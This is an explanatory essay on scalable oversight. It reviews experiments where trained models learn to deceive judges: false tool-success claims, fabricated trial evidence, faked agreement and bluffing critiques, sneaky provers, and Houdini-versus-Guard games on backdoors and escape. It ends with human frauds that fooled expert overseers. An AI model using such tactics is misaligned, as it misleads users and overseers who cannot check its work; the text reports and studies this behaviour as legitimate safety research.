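- It tried to put the user off, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.
- It carried on as if it had never called the tool, and asked for more details.

Unlike the reading model, the assistant had the truth available and could have reported it with no extra effort. But it could not earn a good rating by doing the task, because the tool never worked. It learned to lie because the user did not want the honest report and could not check the false one. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a permanently broken tool is unrealistic. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does.

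Another model, GPT-4o mini, then read the conversations and removed any it judged harmful from the training data. For this task it could see the tool's error, and its instructions explained that hiding errors from the user was deception. The assistant no longer learned to claim false successes, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead, which the filter often missed. Filtering out false statements may therefore select for misleading ones, like the true but one-sided claims in the conspiracy experiments.

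Training can also produce harmful behaviour that average scores miss. In conversations modelled on therapy, the researchers made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while behaving properly with the rest. Its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity did not change. All the users were simulated, but OpenAI later withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o that real people were using.

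### Evidence the juror could not see

In the Old Bailey experiment by Wei and colleagues, training prosecutor models to persuade a juror led them to fabricate more evidence, even though they were instructed to be honest. A claim counted as fabricated if it introduced a specific fact that was in neither the prosecutor's evidence list nor the description of the charge. The juror could not see the list and was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so an invented witness could be as persuasive as a real one.

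Over 100 training steps, the prosecutors also learned to move a doubtful juror's belief in guilt much further. The average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of two prosecutor models and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. In one case about a sailor's stolen clothes, the trained prosecutor cited a surveillance video from a pub, which could not have existed because the trials in the collection took place between 1674 and 1913.

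The trained prosecutor fabricated evidence in 73% of trials when the juror started out undecided, and in nearly all trials when a more sceptical juror started at a 10% probability of guilt. A judge that demands stronger evidence but cannot check it gives the generator more reason to invent some.

Honest methods worked too, since appeals to logic were associated with large changes in belief. But the reward did not favour honest methods over fabrication, and the researchers tried several ways to change the outcome.

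Listing the forbidden tactics in the prosecutor's instructions reduced their use at first, but the effect faded during training. The prosecutor sometimes noted in its reasoning that a tactic was forbidden and then used it anyway. Teaching the prosecutor to recognise fabricated claims made it nearly perfect at spotting them, but it used about as many forbidden tactics as before because the reward for inventing evidence had not changed.

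Penalties worked better. An AI auditor that could see the evidence list checked each trial for 11 forbidden tactics, and each one it found reduced the prosecutor's reward. After 200 steps, the prosecutors used about 55% fewer of these tactics. Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, such as dictating the probability the juror should assign. False and distorted evidence was harder to remove. The prosecutors also became less persuasive than those trained without penalties, increasing the juror's change of belief by only about a quarter during training.

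The auditor is also a judge, so training can exploit its mistakes too. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 trials, but seeing those verdicts may have made them more likely to agree. The same model played both auditor and juror, so the two may share blind spots. The prosecutor always argued for conviction, and the researchers did not score the juror's verdicts against the defendant's actual guilt. The experiment therefore measures how training affects the evidence offered to a judge, not how often training leads the judge to the wrong verdict.

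## Experiments that train a model and its critic together

The auditor in the Old Bailey experiment never changed, so the prosecutors had one fixed set of weaknesses to learn. A critic that trains alongside the generator can keep finding new faults as the generator changes. But the critic's reward also depends on the judge's verdict, so it too has a reason to mislead the judge.

### The rules of the game

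Kenton and colleagues tested this arrangement at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems. Each contest had four steps:

1. The generator reasons privately about a problem and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, the judge, reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
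4. The generator's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest.

Whatever one side gains, the other loses, and the critic gains from a rejection whether or not the solution was right.

A single model of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both generator and critic, under different instructions, and learned from both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers kept fixed throughout training. The problems resembled those in AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The generator started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge, as a developer's next model might overtake the older one that supervises it.

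For comparison, the researchers also trained the generator against the judge with no critic, and directly on the answer key.

### Measuring the judge's reliability

To see whether the judge was being fooled, Kenton and colleagues compared its verdicts with the answer key and calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of right answers that the judge accepts, FN the right answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and TN the wrong answers it rejects. Then

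MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A judge that is always right scores 1, one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1.

Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives it an MCC of 0.61. If the generator then learns to exploit the judge, the judge might accept 69 of the right solutions and 24 of the wrong ones. Its MCC would fall to 0.33, although its share of correct verdicts would fall only from 84% to 75%. In the odds formula from the counting argument, the judge's approval would multiply the odds that an answer is right by about 1.2, down from 3. MCC also falls when a judge starts rejecting right answers, so a drop in MCC can be a sign of deception by a critic as well as by a generator.

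### Training with and without the critic

Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. With a critic, the judge's MCC held for much longer and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% | 4 |
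| Answer key | 77.3% | 1 |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The gain is small, and it is less certain than it looks because the four runs with a critic differed in their word limits or instructions and the answer-key figure comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

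The stability after the peak is more useful than the extra two points, because a developer with no answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so cannot know when to stop training. However, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the runs with a critic to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the generator to solve problems. Slower learning may therefore explain part of the delay before the judge's reliability declined.

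The generator that faced the judge alone learned crude tricks, such as writing comments into its solutions as if the judge or an opponent had already agreed with it. It did this in about 90% of its outputs by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile the judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types them from the top. Given only that letter 8 has been typed by lunch, the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The generator reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, which gives 2^7 = 128 orders. It wrongly assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. The secretary may have already typed letter 9, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon, so the correct count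 is 704. The solution included remarks from an imaginary opponent who could find no flaws, and the judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted it.

Against a real critic, the generator dropped most of these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one contest, it based its answer on a limiting case that no three positive numbers can reach. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge ruled against the generator.

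Other ways of helping the judge did worse than leaving it unaided. When the researchers showed it two solutions and asked which was better, the generator learned to exploit it even faster.

### When being right was the easier way to win

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the generator to deceive the judge by hiding a subtle mistake in its solution and giving a wrong final answer. Its accuracy started much lower than under normal instructions, but training raised it to a similar peak, with or without a critic. Late in training, the generator ignored the instruction and solved the problems. The researchers think this was the easier way to win.

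With the judge alone, the generator still exploited it later. This fits the earlier account, in which exploiting the judge's mistakes becomes the easier way to earn reward once a generator runs out of problems it can solve. As the researchers say, instructing a model to deceive is a mild test, because a model that had learned deception through training might not give it up so easily.

Tricks that fool a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. The generator trained on the answer key then did much better on its practice problems than on new ones, while the generator trained on the judge's verdicts had a much smaller gap. They suggest, as an intuition, that the judge's weaknesses may be the same from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the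 question, but they say they do not yet understand the cause. If they are right, a generator can learn one trick on a few problems and then produce convincing falsehoods on the rest with almost no further learning.

### The critic exploits the judge as well

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques. The generator's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalise the critic for exceeding the limit. They think "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players in some way.

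The limit did not make the critic honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, because conceding brought no reward. It learned to point out steps the generator had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues describe critiques full of bold type and capitals in which the critic demanded a verdict against the solution for some catastrophic flaw.

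The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the generator reply to the critique brought the generator's accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge, but the generator also learned to shout and make accusations in its replies.

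The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to the generator's solution, while the generator has to write a solution that will survive any attack. Kenton and colleagues accept this advantage because they plan to discard the critic after training and keep only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as hard as possible, and consider it acceptable for the critic to lie as long as the answers improve.

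Training can still work when the critic exaggerates, up to a point. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones after reading honest critiques, but 40% and 5% after reading exaggerated ones. Even with the exaggerated critiques, the judge accepts right solutions eight times as often as wrong ones, so training favours them. But if the critic persuades the judge to reject nearly every solution, right and wrong solutions both earn almost no reward, and training no longer favours the right ones.

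A word limit also restricts an honest critic, who may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. Another experiment suggests that explaining an error is harder than recognizing one. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train only the critic, keeping the generator fixed. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the true verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could apparently recognize the truth better than it could convince the judge of it, either because the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or because they were too hard to change. This difference between critic and judge also matters when the debaters are untrained, a case that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines.

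### Two studies that point in other directions

Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a generator and critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that work, the generator became more accurate, but the critic increasingly deceived the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy. The open model Wells and colleagues used, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of their problems, which came from the public MATH collection, and their judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by cutting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a more capable model, so their generator and critic still had much to learn.

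On an easy task, a critic has few real errors to report, so training would push it towards spurious objections. A critic that reports only real errors can win at most about one contest in ten if 90% of solutions are right, and about one in three if 65% are right. But the difference between easy and hard tasks shrinks as the generator improves, and the DeepMind critic also stopped conceding late in training.

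The word limit may matter as much as the difficulty of the problems. The DeepMind critic also deceived the judge when it had no word limit, which matches the other study's result. Training on the MATH problems under a strict word limit would help separate the effect of the limit from that of difficulty.

Gould and colleagues (2026) question whether the critic needs any training. According to Kenton and colleagues, this work used best-of-N selection, which keeps the best-scoring of *N* drafts, as a low-compute stand-in for training. Adding a critic made the chosen solutions more accurate, but optimizing the critic as well improved accuracy little further. Kenton and colleagues found nearly the opposite in preliminary training runs, where a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic.

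One possible explanation for this is that selection, unlike training, can only pick from what the model already writes. If a trick appears in one draft in 10,000, a set of ten drafts will contain it about 0.1% of the time, so selection will nearly always miss it, while long training could find it. A fixed critic may therefore be enough against a generator that has been through mild selection, but fail against one that has been trained against it for thousands of steps. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation remains a guess.

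### Earlier training with assigned sides

Before 2026, researchers had mostly trained debaters to defend whichever answer they were given. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate reading questions from QuALITY, the dataset used in the earlier debate experiments, before a judge that could not see the story. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on people's verdicts, because the original agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

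At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers played out the rest of the debate from each one and trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. They trained consultants, which argue without an opponent, in a similar way.

The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% at the start. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when it read debates between fully trained debaters, although training had not used the correct answers as a reward. Consultants also became more convincing, but this did not make the judge more accurate.

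After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. The consultants seemed to quote less, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech repeated the first. When a different model judged the same contests, its rankings of the debaters almost matched the original judge's (correlation 0.98), but its rankings of the consultants matched much less closely (0.51). The consultants had probably learned quirks of the judge they trained against, while the debaters had learned something more general.

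To find out why debate helped, the researchers compared it with three ways of using consultants.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One side's case | 68% |
| Each side's case separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Both cases together, with no replies | 75% |
| A debate with replies | 77% |

Most of the gain came from hearing both sides, and the judge was just as accurate when the debaters could not reply to each other. This casts some doubt on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, because refutation hardly seemed to matter. However, the models were small and may have been too weak to refute each other well. The study also measured whether the judge picked the right side, not whether training would make a generator give better answers of its own.

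### Training the judge against a liar

Another way to protect a judge is to train it on attempts to fool it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family. They instructed one model to play two roles, and rewarded it for convincing the judge with correct solutions as a "helpful" prover and with wrong ones as a "sneaky" prover. After each round, they trained a fresh copy of the judge on solutions from all rounds so far. Unlike Kenton and colleagues, they used the known answers to reward the provers and to train the judge.

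They then measured how many training steps a new sneaky prover needed before its wrong solutions convinced the judge. This is one of the few direct measurements of how hard it is to learn to produce convincing falsehoods. The number of steps generally rose from round to round, and it also depended on the judge's size, measured by the computation originally used to train it. When the judge was a thousandth of the prover's size, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until the fourth round. When it was a hundredth of the prover's size, no attack after the initial round worked within 8,000 steps.

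Larger judges did not always work better. A judge as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because a prover can predict the mistakes of a judge so similar to itself. A judge a ten-thousandth of the prover's size made training unstable. The researchers had not tuned the settings for every size, so these limits may not be firm.

The sneaky solutions that still worked became subtler. Early ones contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones often had a single flaw in otherwise sound reasoning, such as a sentence translated into the wrong equation. Human checkers, who had 45 seconds per solution, got worse at spotting the sneaky solutions over the rounds, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that the human study was a pilot with design flaws.

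The same checkers became more accurate and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions. But when the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible, and people struggled to assess even the correct ones. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution so that a weaker judge can check it. The paper reports stable training without the tax.

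To train the judge, both forms of the game need some way to know which solutions are wrong. Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less useful on problems where right answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They hope that what a judge learns on checkable problems will carry over to those problems, but they trained on only one set of problems, so they did not test this.

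## How results change as the generator outgrows the judge

Most of the experiments so far paired one generator with one judge, or with a few judges of similar ability. The dispute is about what happens as generators improve, because a judge that copes with one model may fail with the next. To measure that trend, researchers have to repeat the same test with different gaps in ability between generator and judge. They can widen the gap by strengthening the generator or weakening the judge, and the effects may differ. A weaker judge understands less of the task, while a stronger generator solves more of it but may also find new ways to mislead.

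### Rating both sides of a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had up to 14 language models play both sides of four games. The "Houdini" tries to defeat oversight and the "Guard" tries to prevent that. From the results, the researchers gave each model two ratings per game, one for each role, on the Elo scale used in chess. If *H* is the Houdini's rating and *G* is the Guard's, then

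chance that the Guard wins = 1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equally rated players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena. They expected a model's game rating to stay flat while the model is too weak to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off once more ability makes no difference. A counting game fits this pattern. Players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Once a model learns to always leave the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16, its play can't improve further.

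| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Who gains from general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers, who vote on whom to expel | Both sides, but the villagers gain more |
| Debate | Two debaters defend opposite answers, and the judge is the Guard | The judge |
| Backdoor code | Hide a fault in a program that still passes its tests | Both sides, but the Houdini gains more |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in a simulated story | The Guard |

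In debate, a judge's success depended mainly on its own ability and hardly at all on the debaters' ability. This is probably because the same model argued both sides, so a stronger model improved the false case as much as the true one. The result held for three of the four question sets. On the other set, more capable models were not much better at judging or debating.

The backdoor game favoured stronger attackers, but only because they wrote more backdoors that worked. The Guard was no more likely to miss a working backdoor when a more capable model had written it. Engels and colleagues point out that most of these backdoors were simple and would often be obvious to a human reader, so the game may have given stronger models little opportunity to disguise theirs better.

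### Overseeing in steps

Developers might avoid facing a large gap between generator and judge all at once by using nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. This works only if every step succeeds.

In one example from Engels and colleagues, a Guard is 500 points behind the target in general ability. The game favours the Guard, so it is only 300 points behind in the game, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's game rating. If the Guard oversees the target directly, the formula gives it a 15% chance of success. If developers add a model halfway between them, the Guard oversees that model, which is only 50 points ahead in the game, and succeeds 43% of the time. The halfway model then oversees the target with the same odds, so both steps succeed about 18% of the time (0.43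 × 0.43). With three steps, the success rate drops to 16% because more steps can fail. For a general gap of 1,000 points, the best plan has four steps and succeeds about 3% of the time.

The intermediate model helps only because the game favours the Guard. If equally capable models were evenly matched, direct oversight would be the best option and would succeed about 5% of the time in this case.

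For the four real games, the researchers estimated the chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points stronger, using the best number of steps. The chance was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoor code and 9.4% for wargames, and it was lower for stronger systems. Even the debate figure is poor, since a judge who tossed a coin would pick the right side half the time. The wargame figure is low even though extra ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini, probably because the Guard started far behind.

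These estimates extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The tested models' general scores ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so the largest gap was 274 points. In the backdoor game, even the strongest attackers won at most about half their contests against the weakest Guards, so the 10% figure depends on the attackers' steep line continuing.

### When the critic knows more than the judge

In those debates, the judge did not have the source text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, tested judges who could see everything. A strong model wrote an answer, a copy of it acted as critic, choosing whether to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the consultancy comparison, the strong model defended its own answer with no critic, so it was not forced to defend a falsehood. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120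 logic puzzles in which the answer must match a hidden grid exactly.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. For one class of answers, such as the wrong ones, let TP be the number the judge correctly puts in the class, FP the number it wrongly puts there and FN the number it misses. Then

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right and a judge accepts all 100. The judge is 70% accurate, but its F1 is 0.82 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. Macro-F1 is therefore useful for detecting judges that trust the generator by default.

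| Debaters and judge | Task | Debaters solve alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
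| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The last two results could easily be chance. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, which was still significant. The gains therefore range from about 7 to 16 points. In the three pairs where debate helped, it did so mainly by making judges accept wrong answers less often. The false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while judges rejected right answers about as often as before.

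On the code tasks, whether debate helped a pair depended on the critic-judge gap, which is how much better the critic was than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at this. The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which pairs benefited, since debate helped the pair whose solving rates differed by 8.5 points and failed for the pairs whose rates differed by 8.7 and 13.2 points.

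The judges in those two pairs also stopped checking. Reviewers read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see whether the judges had worked through the problem themselves. In the three successful pairs, judges did so at least 78% of the time in every format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

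In another test, the researchers kept the Qwen debates on code but closed the size gap by replacing the judge with a model as large as the debaters. The judge's macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while its score after debate stayed at about 0.84, so debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate therefore helped the weaker judge more, and after debate the weaker judge scored about as well as the stronger one.

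However, the judges that benefited scored within three points of the critic, so their verdicts were roughly as good as the critic's. That would be dangerous if the critic learned to mislead them. Nobody trained these critics, whereas the DeepMind critic described earlier learned to bluff when it faced a handicapped judge.

The researchers caution that five pairs support a hypothesis but don't establish a law. The critic's advantage and the judge's habit of checking were present or absent together, so the study can't show whether either is enough on its own. It measured only the quality of verdicts and did not train anything on them. The critic's opening message accounted for nearly all the gain. Further replies added nothing, though replies helped Kenton and colleagues' weaker judge during training.

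### Harder to criticize, better at criticizing

Before most of this work, OpenAI researchers trained five models of different sizes to summarize passages and to criticize summaries (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). The share of summaries in which people found no fault rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the best. Some of that increase came from better summaries. But even among summaries where people had found a fault, a critic of a given size was less likely to produce a helpful criticism if a larger model had written the summary.

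The faults in larger models' summaries were harder to find, but larger models were also better critics, and this second effect was stronger. When models criticized their own faulty summaries, people rated the larger models' criticisms as helpful more often. When a writer had deliberately hidden a flaw in a summary, people found it 45% of the time with the best model's help and 27% without it.

This trend favours the optimists, but it was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition and sorting words, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it was fundamental. They had trained the models to imitate people and did not know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning, in which the generator could learn to hide its faults.

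They also tested whether a model can explain the faults it detects. They chose the better of two summaries either by the model's rating of whether each had flaws or by the severity of the flaws its written criticisms identified. Choosing by rating gave better summaries, and the advantage stayed about the same as models grew. Larger models therefore still seemed to detect problems that they did not put into words, and a judge who relies on their explanations cannot use that knowledge.

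### Is it the gap or the judge?

Newer measurements differ on which side gains more from ability. In Engels and colleagues' games, overseers gained more in Mafia, debate and wargames, and attackers gained more in backdoor code. Which side gains faster can matter more than the gap in general ability. Suppose an attacker and an overseer always have equal general ability and start with equal ratings, but each general point adds one point to the attacker's rating and only half a point to the overseer's. The overseer's chance of winning then falls from 50% to 24% after both gain 400 general points, and to 9% after 800.

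Kenton and colleagues attribute the exploitation of judges to the capability gap between generator and judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tested this explanation in 12 training conditions where the judge was at least as capable as the generator. Training still raised the judge's acceptance rate in all 11 conditions where the researchers recorded it, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points. Training on correct answers with the same method raised accuracy by 5.4 points for one generator but only 2.2 points for another. The smaller gain could be chance, so the judge may not be the reason that generator improved so little.

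The better a judge could tell right answers from wrong ones, the less the generator came to fool it (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The study could not formally separate this effect from the effect of the gap between generator and judge. It does suggest that a generator can exploit a judge it has not outgrown, and that improving the judge helps even then. It provides no direct evidence about judges far weaker than the generator.

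Weak judges may need a different protocol. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested one in which two consultants work through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus. With the same consultants, this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger judges. The researchers think weak judges find it easier to check an agreed line of reasoning than to decide between two sophisticated arguments. This pattern appeared with only one pair of consultants, and judge strength made no significant difference with the other pair. A consensus could also mislead the judge if both consultants shared an error or had a reason to agree on a falsehood.

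### How far the tested gaps reach

At the largest gap in Engels and colleagues' games, Chatbot Arena users would prefer the stronger model's answer about 83% of the time. In the Elasky study, the widest gap was between debaters that solved 62.5% of the logic puzzles and a judge that solved 12.5%. That judge could still check a proposed rule against the examples. No judge in either study faced a system whose work it could not follow at all.

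Extending the trends to such a system assumes that the lines stay straight, but Engels and colleagues' model predicts that they flatten. In the model, a judge below the minimum ability for a task gains nothing from small improvements, and a generator that has found the best strategy gains nothing from further ability. The tested range does not show where either limit lies for a task like reviewing research.

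The general scores are also an uncertain measure of ability. A high Chatbot Arena score may partly reflect skill at pleasing people, which is close to the skill under investigation. Carro and colleagues call their own measure of the gap imperfect. They varied only the judges, so their results don't establish what a stronger debater would do. Other research has found that larger models can be more persuasive.

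The tests with fixed models also assume that the generator's methods stay the same. The Houdinis followed instructions and had not trained against the Guards, so the flat line for their skill does not show that it would stay flat under such training. The hopeful results also depend on judges that improve. If debate works because more capable judges get more out of it, a human judge whose ability stays fixed benefits from AI progress only through AI assistants, which the judge then has to trust.

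## Frauds that convinced expert overseers

Most of the people who judged arguments in the experiments were volunteers with a few minutes and little at stake. Professional overseers have months or years, colleagues to consult and sometimes the legal power to demand documents, yet some have accepted falsehoods for a long time. Official inquiries have examined four such cases: a physicist's results at Bell Labs, an American investment fund, a Dutch psychologist's data and the accounts of a German payments company. In each case, the people who misled the overseers had no obvious advantage over them in ability.

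### Copied curves at Bell Labs

Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported breakthroughs in superconductivity (the flow of electricity without resistance) and molecular electronics. The coauthors, managers and peer reviewers who oversaw his work could judge whether a result made sense, but they had not seen the experiments. In 2002 Bell Labs asked a committee of five physicists and engineers to investigate. *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) found that Schön did almost all the device-making, measurement and data processing alone, and that no colleague witnessed any of the most significant results.

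The committee could not repeat the work either. Schön had deleted nearly all his raw data, reportedly because his old computer did not have enough memory. No working devices remained, and the key equipment no longer produced the unusual results.

Much of the false evidence took little effort to make. Schön reused whole data sets, single curves and parts of curves for different materials, and sometimes plotted mathematical functions in place of measurements. In one paper, two figures show curves for two different molecules that are very similar, down to the noise, though their vertical scales differ by a factor of two. He admitted many of these practices but said he had wanted "a more convincing representation of behavior that was nonetheless observed". Beasley and colleagues concluded that he committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations they examined. They could not directly confirm or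 refute the physical claims.

Other laboratories had tried to reproduce Schön's results. The American Physical Society (APS) quotes Doug Natelson of Rice University, who spent months trying and wondered whether his own inexperience was the problem. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds That One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* reports that managers learned of some faults in Schön's work in autumn 2001 but blamed sloppiness and poor record-keeping.

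Comparing published graphs was the decisive check. *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct* (Durrani, 2002) reports that in 2002 physicists noticed similarities between figures in two of Schön's *Science* papers and one of his *Nature* papers. Drafts of the papers still contained the numbers behind the plots, so the investigating committee could compare the curves in detail. It found the same curve repeated several times in a figure about superconductivity in polythiophene, a plastic. Schön could not explain how those data arose, and Bell Labs fired him that September.

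### Madoff's missing trades

A Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with money from later ones while reporting profits that do not exist. Bernard Madoff ran one alongside a well-known, legitimate trading business. His overseer, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), could demand his records and also ask the institutions that would have handled any real trades, most importantly the Depository Trust Company (DTC), an independent clearing agency.

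The SEC's Inspector General counted six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008 (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). The analyst Harry Markopolos sent one of them in several versions from 2000. By 2005 it was titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and listed about 30 warning signs. In another case, SEC staff found internal emails in which an investment firm's employees had worked out from public information that Madoff could not be trading options as he claimed. The exchanges did not have enough volume, and nobody could plausibly have taken the other side of such large private trades.

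The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations, and came close to the truth several times.

- In 1992, examiners wanted DTC's records but obtained them from Madoff instead of from DTC.
- In one of two examinations in 2004 and 2005, staff drafted a letter asking for independent trading data and never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review.
- In the other, a financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades replied that his account had shown no activity in the period. Nobody followed this up.
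- In a later investigation, staff asked an industry regulator whether Madoff held options on a certain date. The answer was no, and again they took no further step.

In 2006, Madoff gave SEC investigators his Depository Trust Company (DTC) account number under questioning. According to the ABA Journal, he later recalled thinking, "Monday morning, they'll call DTC and this will be over." The SEC never checked the trades with DTC.

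Madoff confessed in December 2008 to running a Ponzi scheme that no examiner had exposed. Such a scheme can fail without an examiner exposing it, because it cannot pay out once withdrawals exceed new deposits.

### Stapel's unused questionnaires

Diederik Stapel, a prominent social psychologist, was a dean at Tilburg University and had worked earlier in Amsterdam and Groningen. His coauthors, doctoral students and reviewers were competent to judge a hypothesis, a questionnaire and a statistical analysis, and his usual method left all three intact. The interim inquiry report, *Interim-rapportage inzake door Prof. Dr. D.A. Stapel gemaakte inbreuk op wetenschappelijke integriteit* (Levelt, Groenhuijsen and Hagenaars, 2011), describes this method as ingenious and simple.

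1. Stapel and a collaborator, usually a student or junior researcher, discussed the hypotheses at length and designed the materials.
2. Nobody ever handed out the questionnaires. In some studies, the school or the participants did not exist or could not be found afterwards.
3. Stapel made up a data set in which most of the predictions came true, and the collaborator analysed it.

He also offered colleagues data sets that he said he had kept for years without finding time to analyse. The Groningen investigators strongly suspected that he sometimes altered or added to real data when the initial results disappointed him.

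Three young researchers and two professors had raised doubts about Stapel's data before 2011, and the professors had called it too good to be true, but nothing came of it. Another three young researchers in his department collected evidence for months and took it to the head of department in August 2011, according to the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees' *Falende wetenschap* (2012), the final report of the three universities' inquiries. The university suspended Stapel within days and soon dismissed him.

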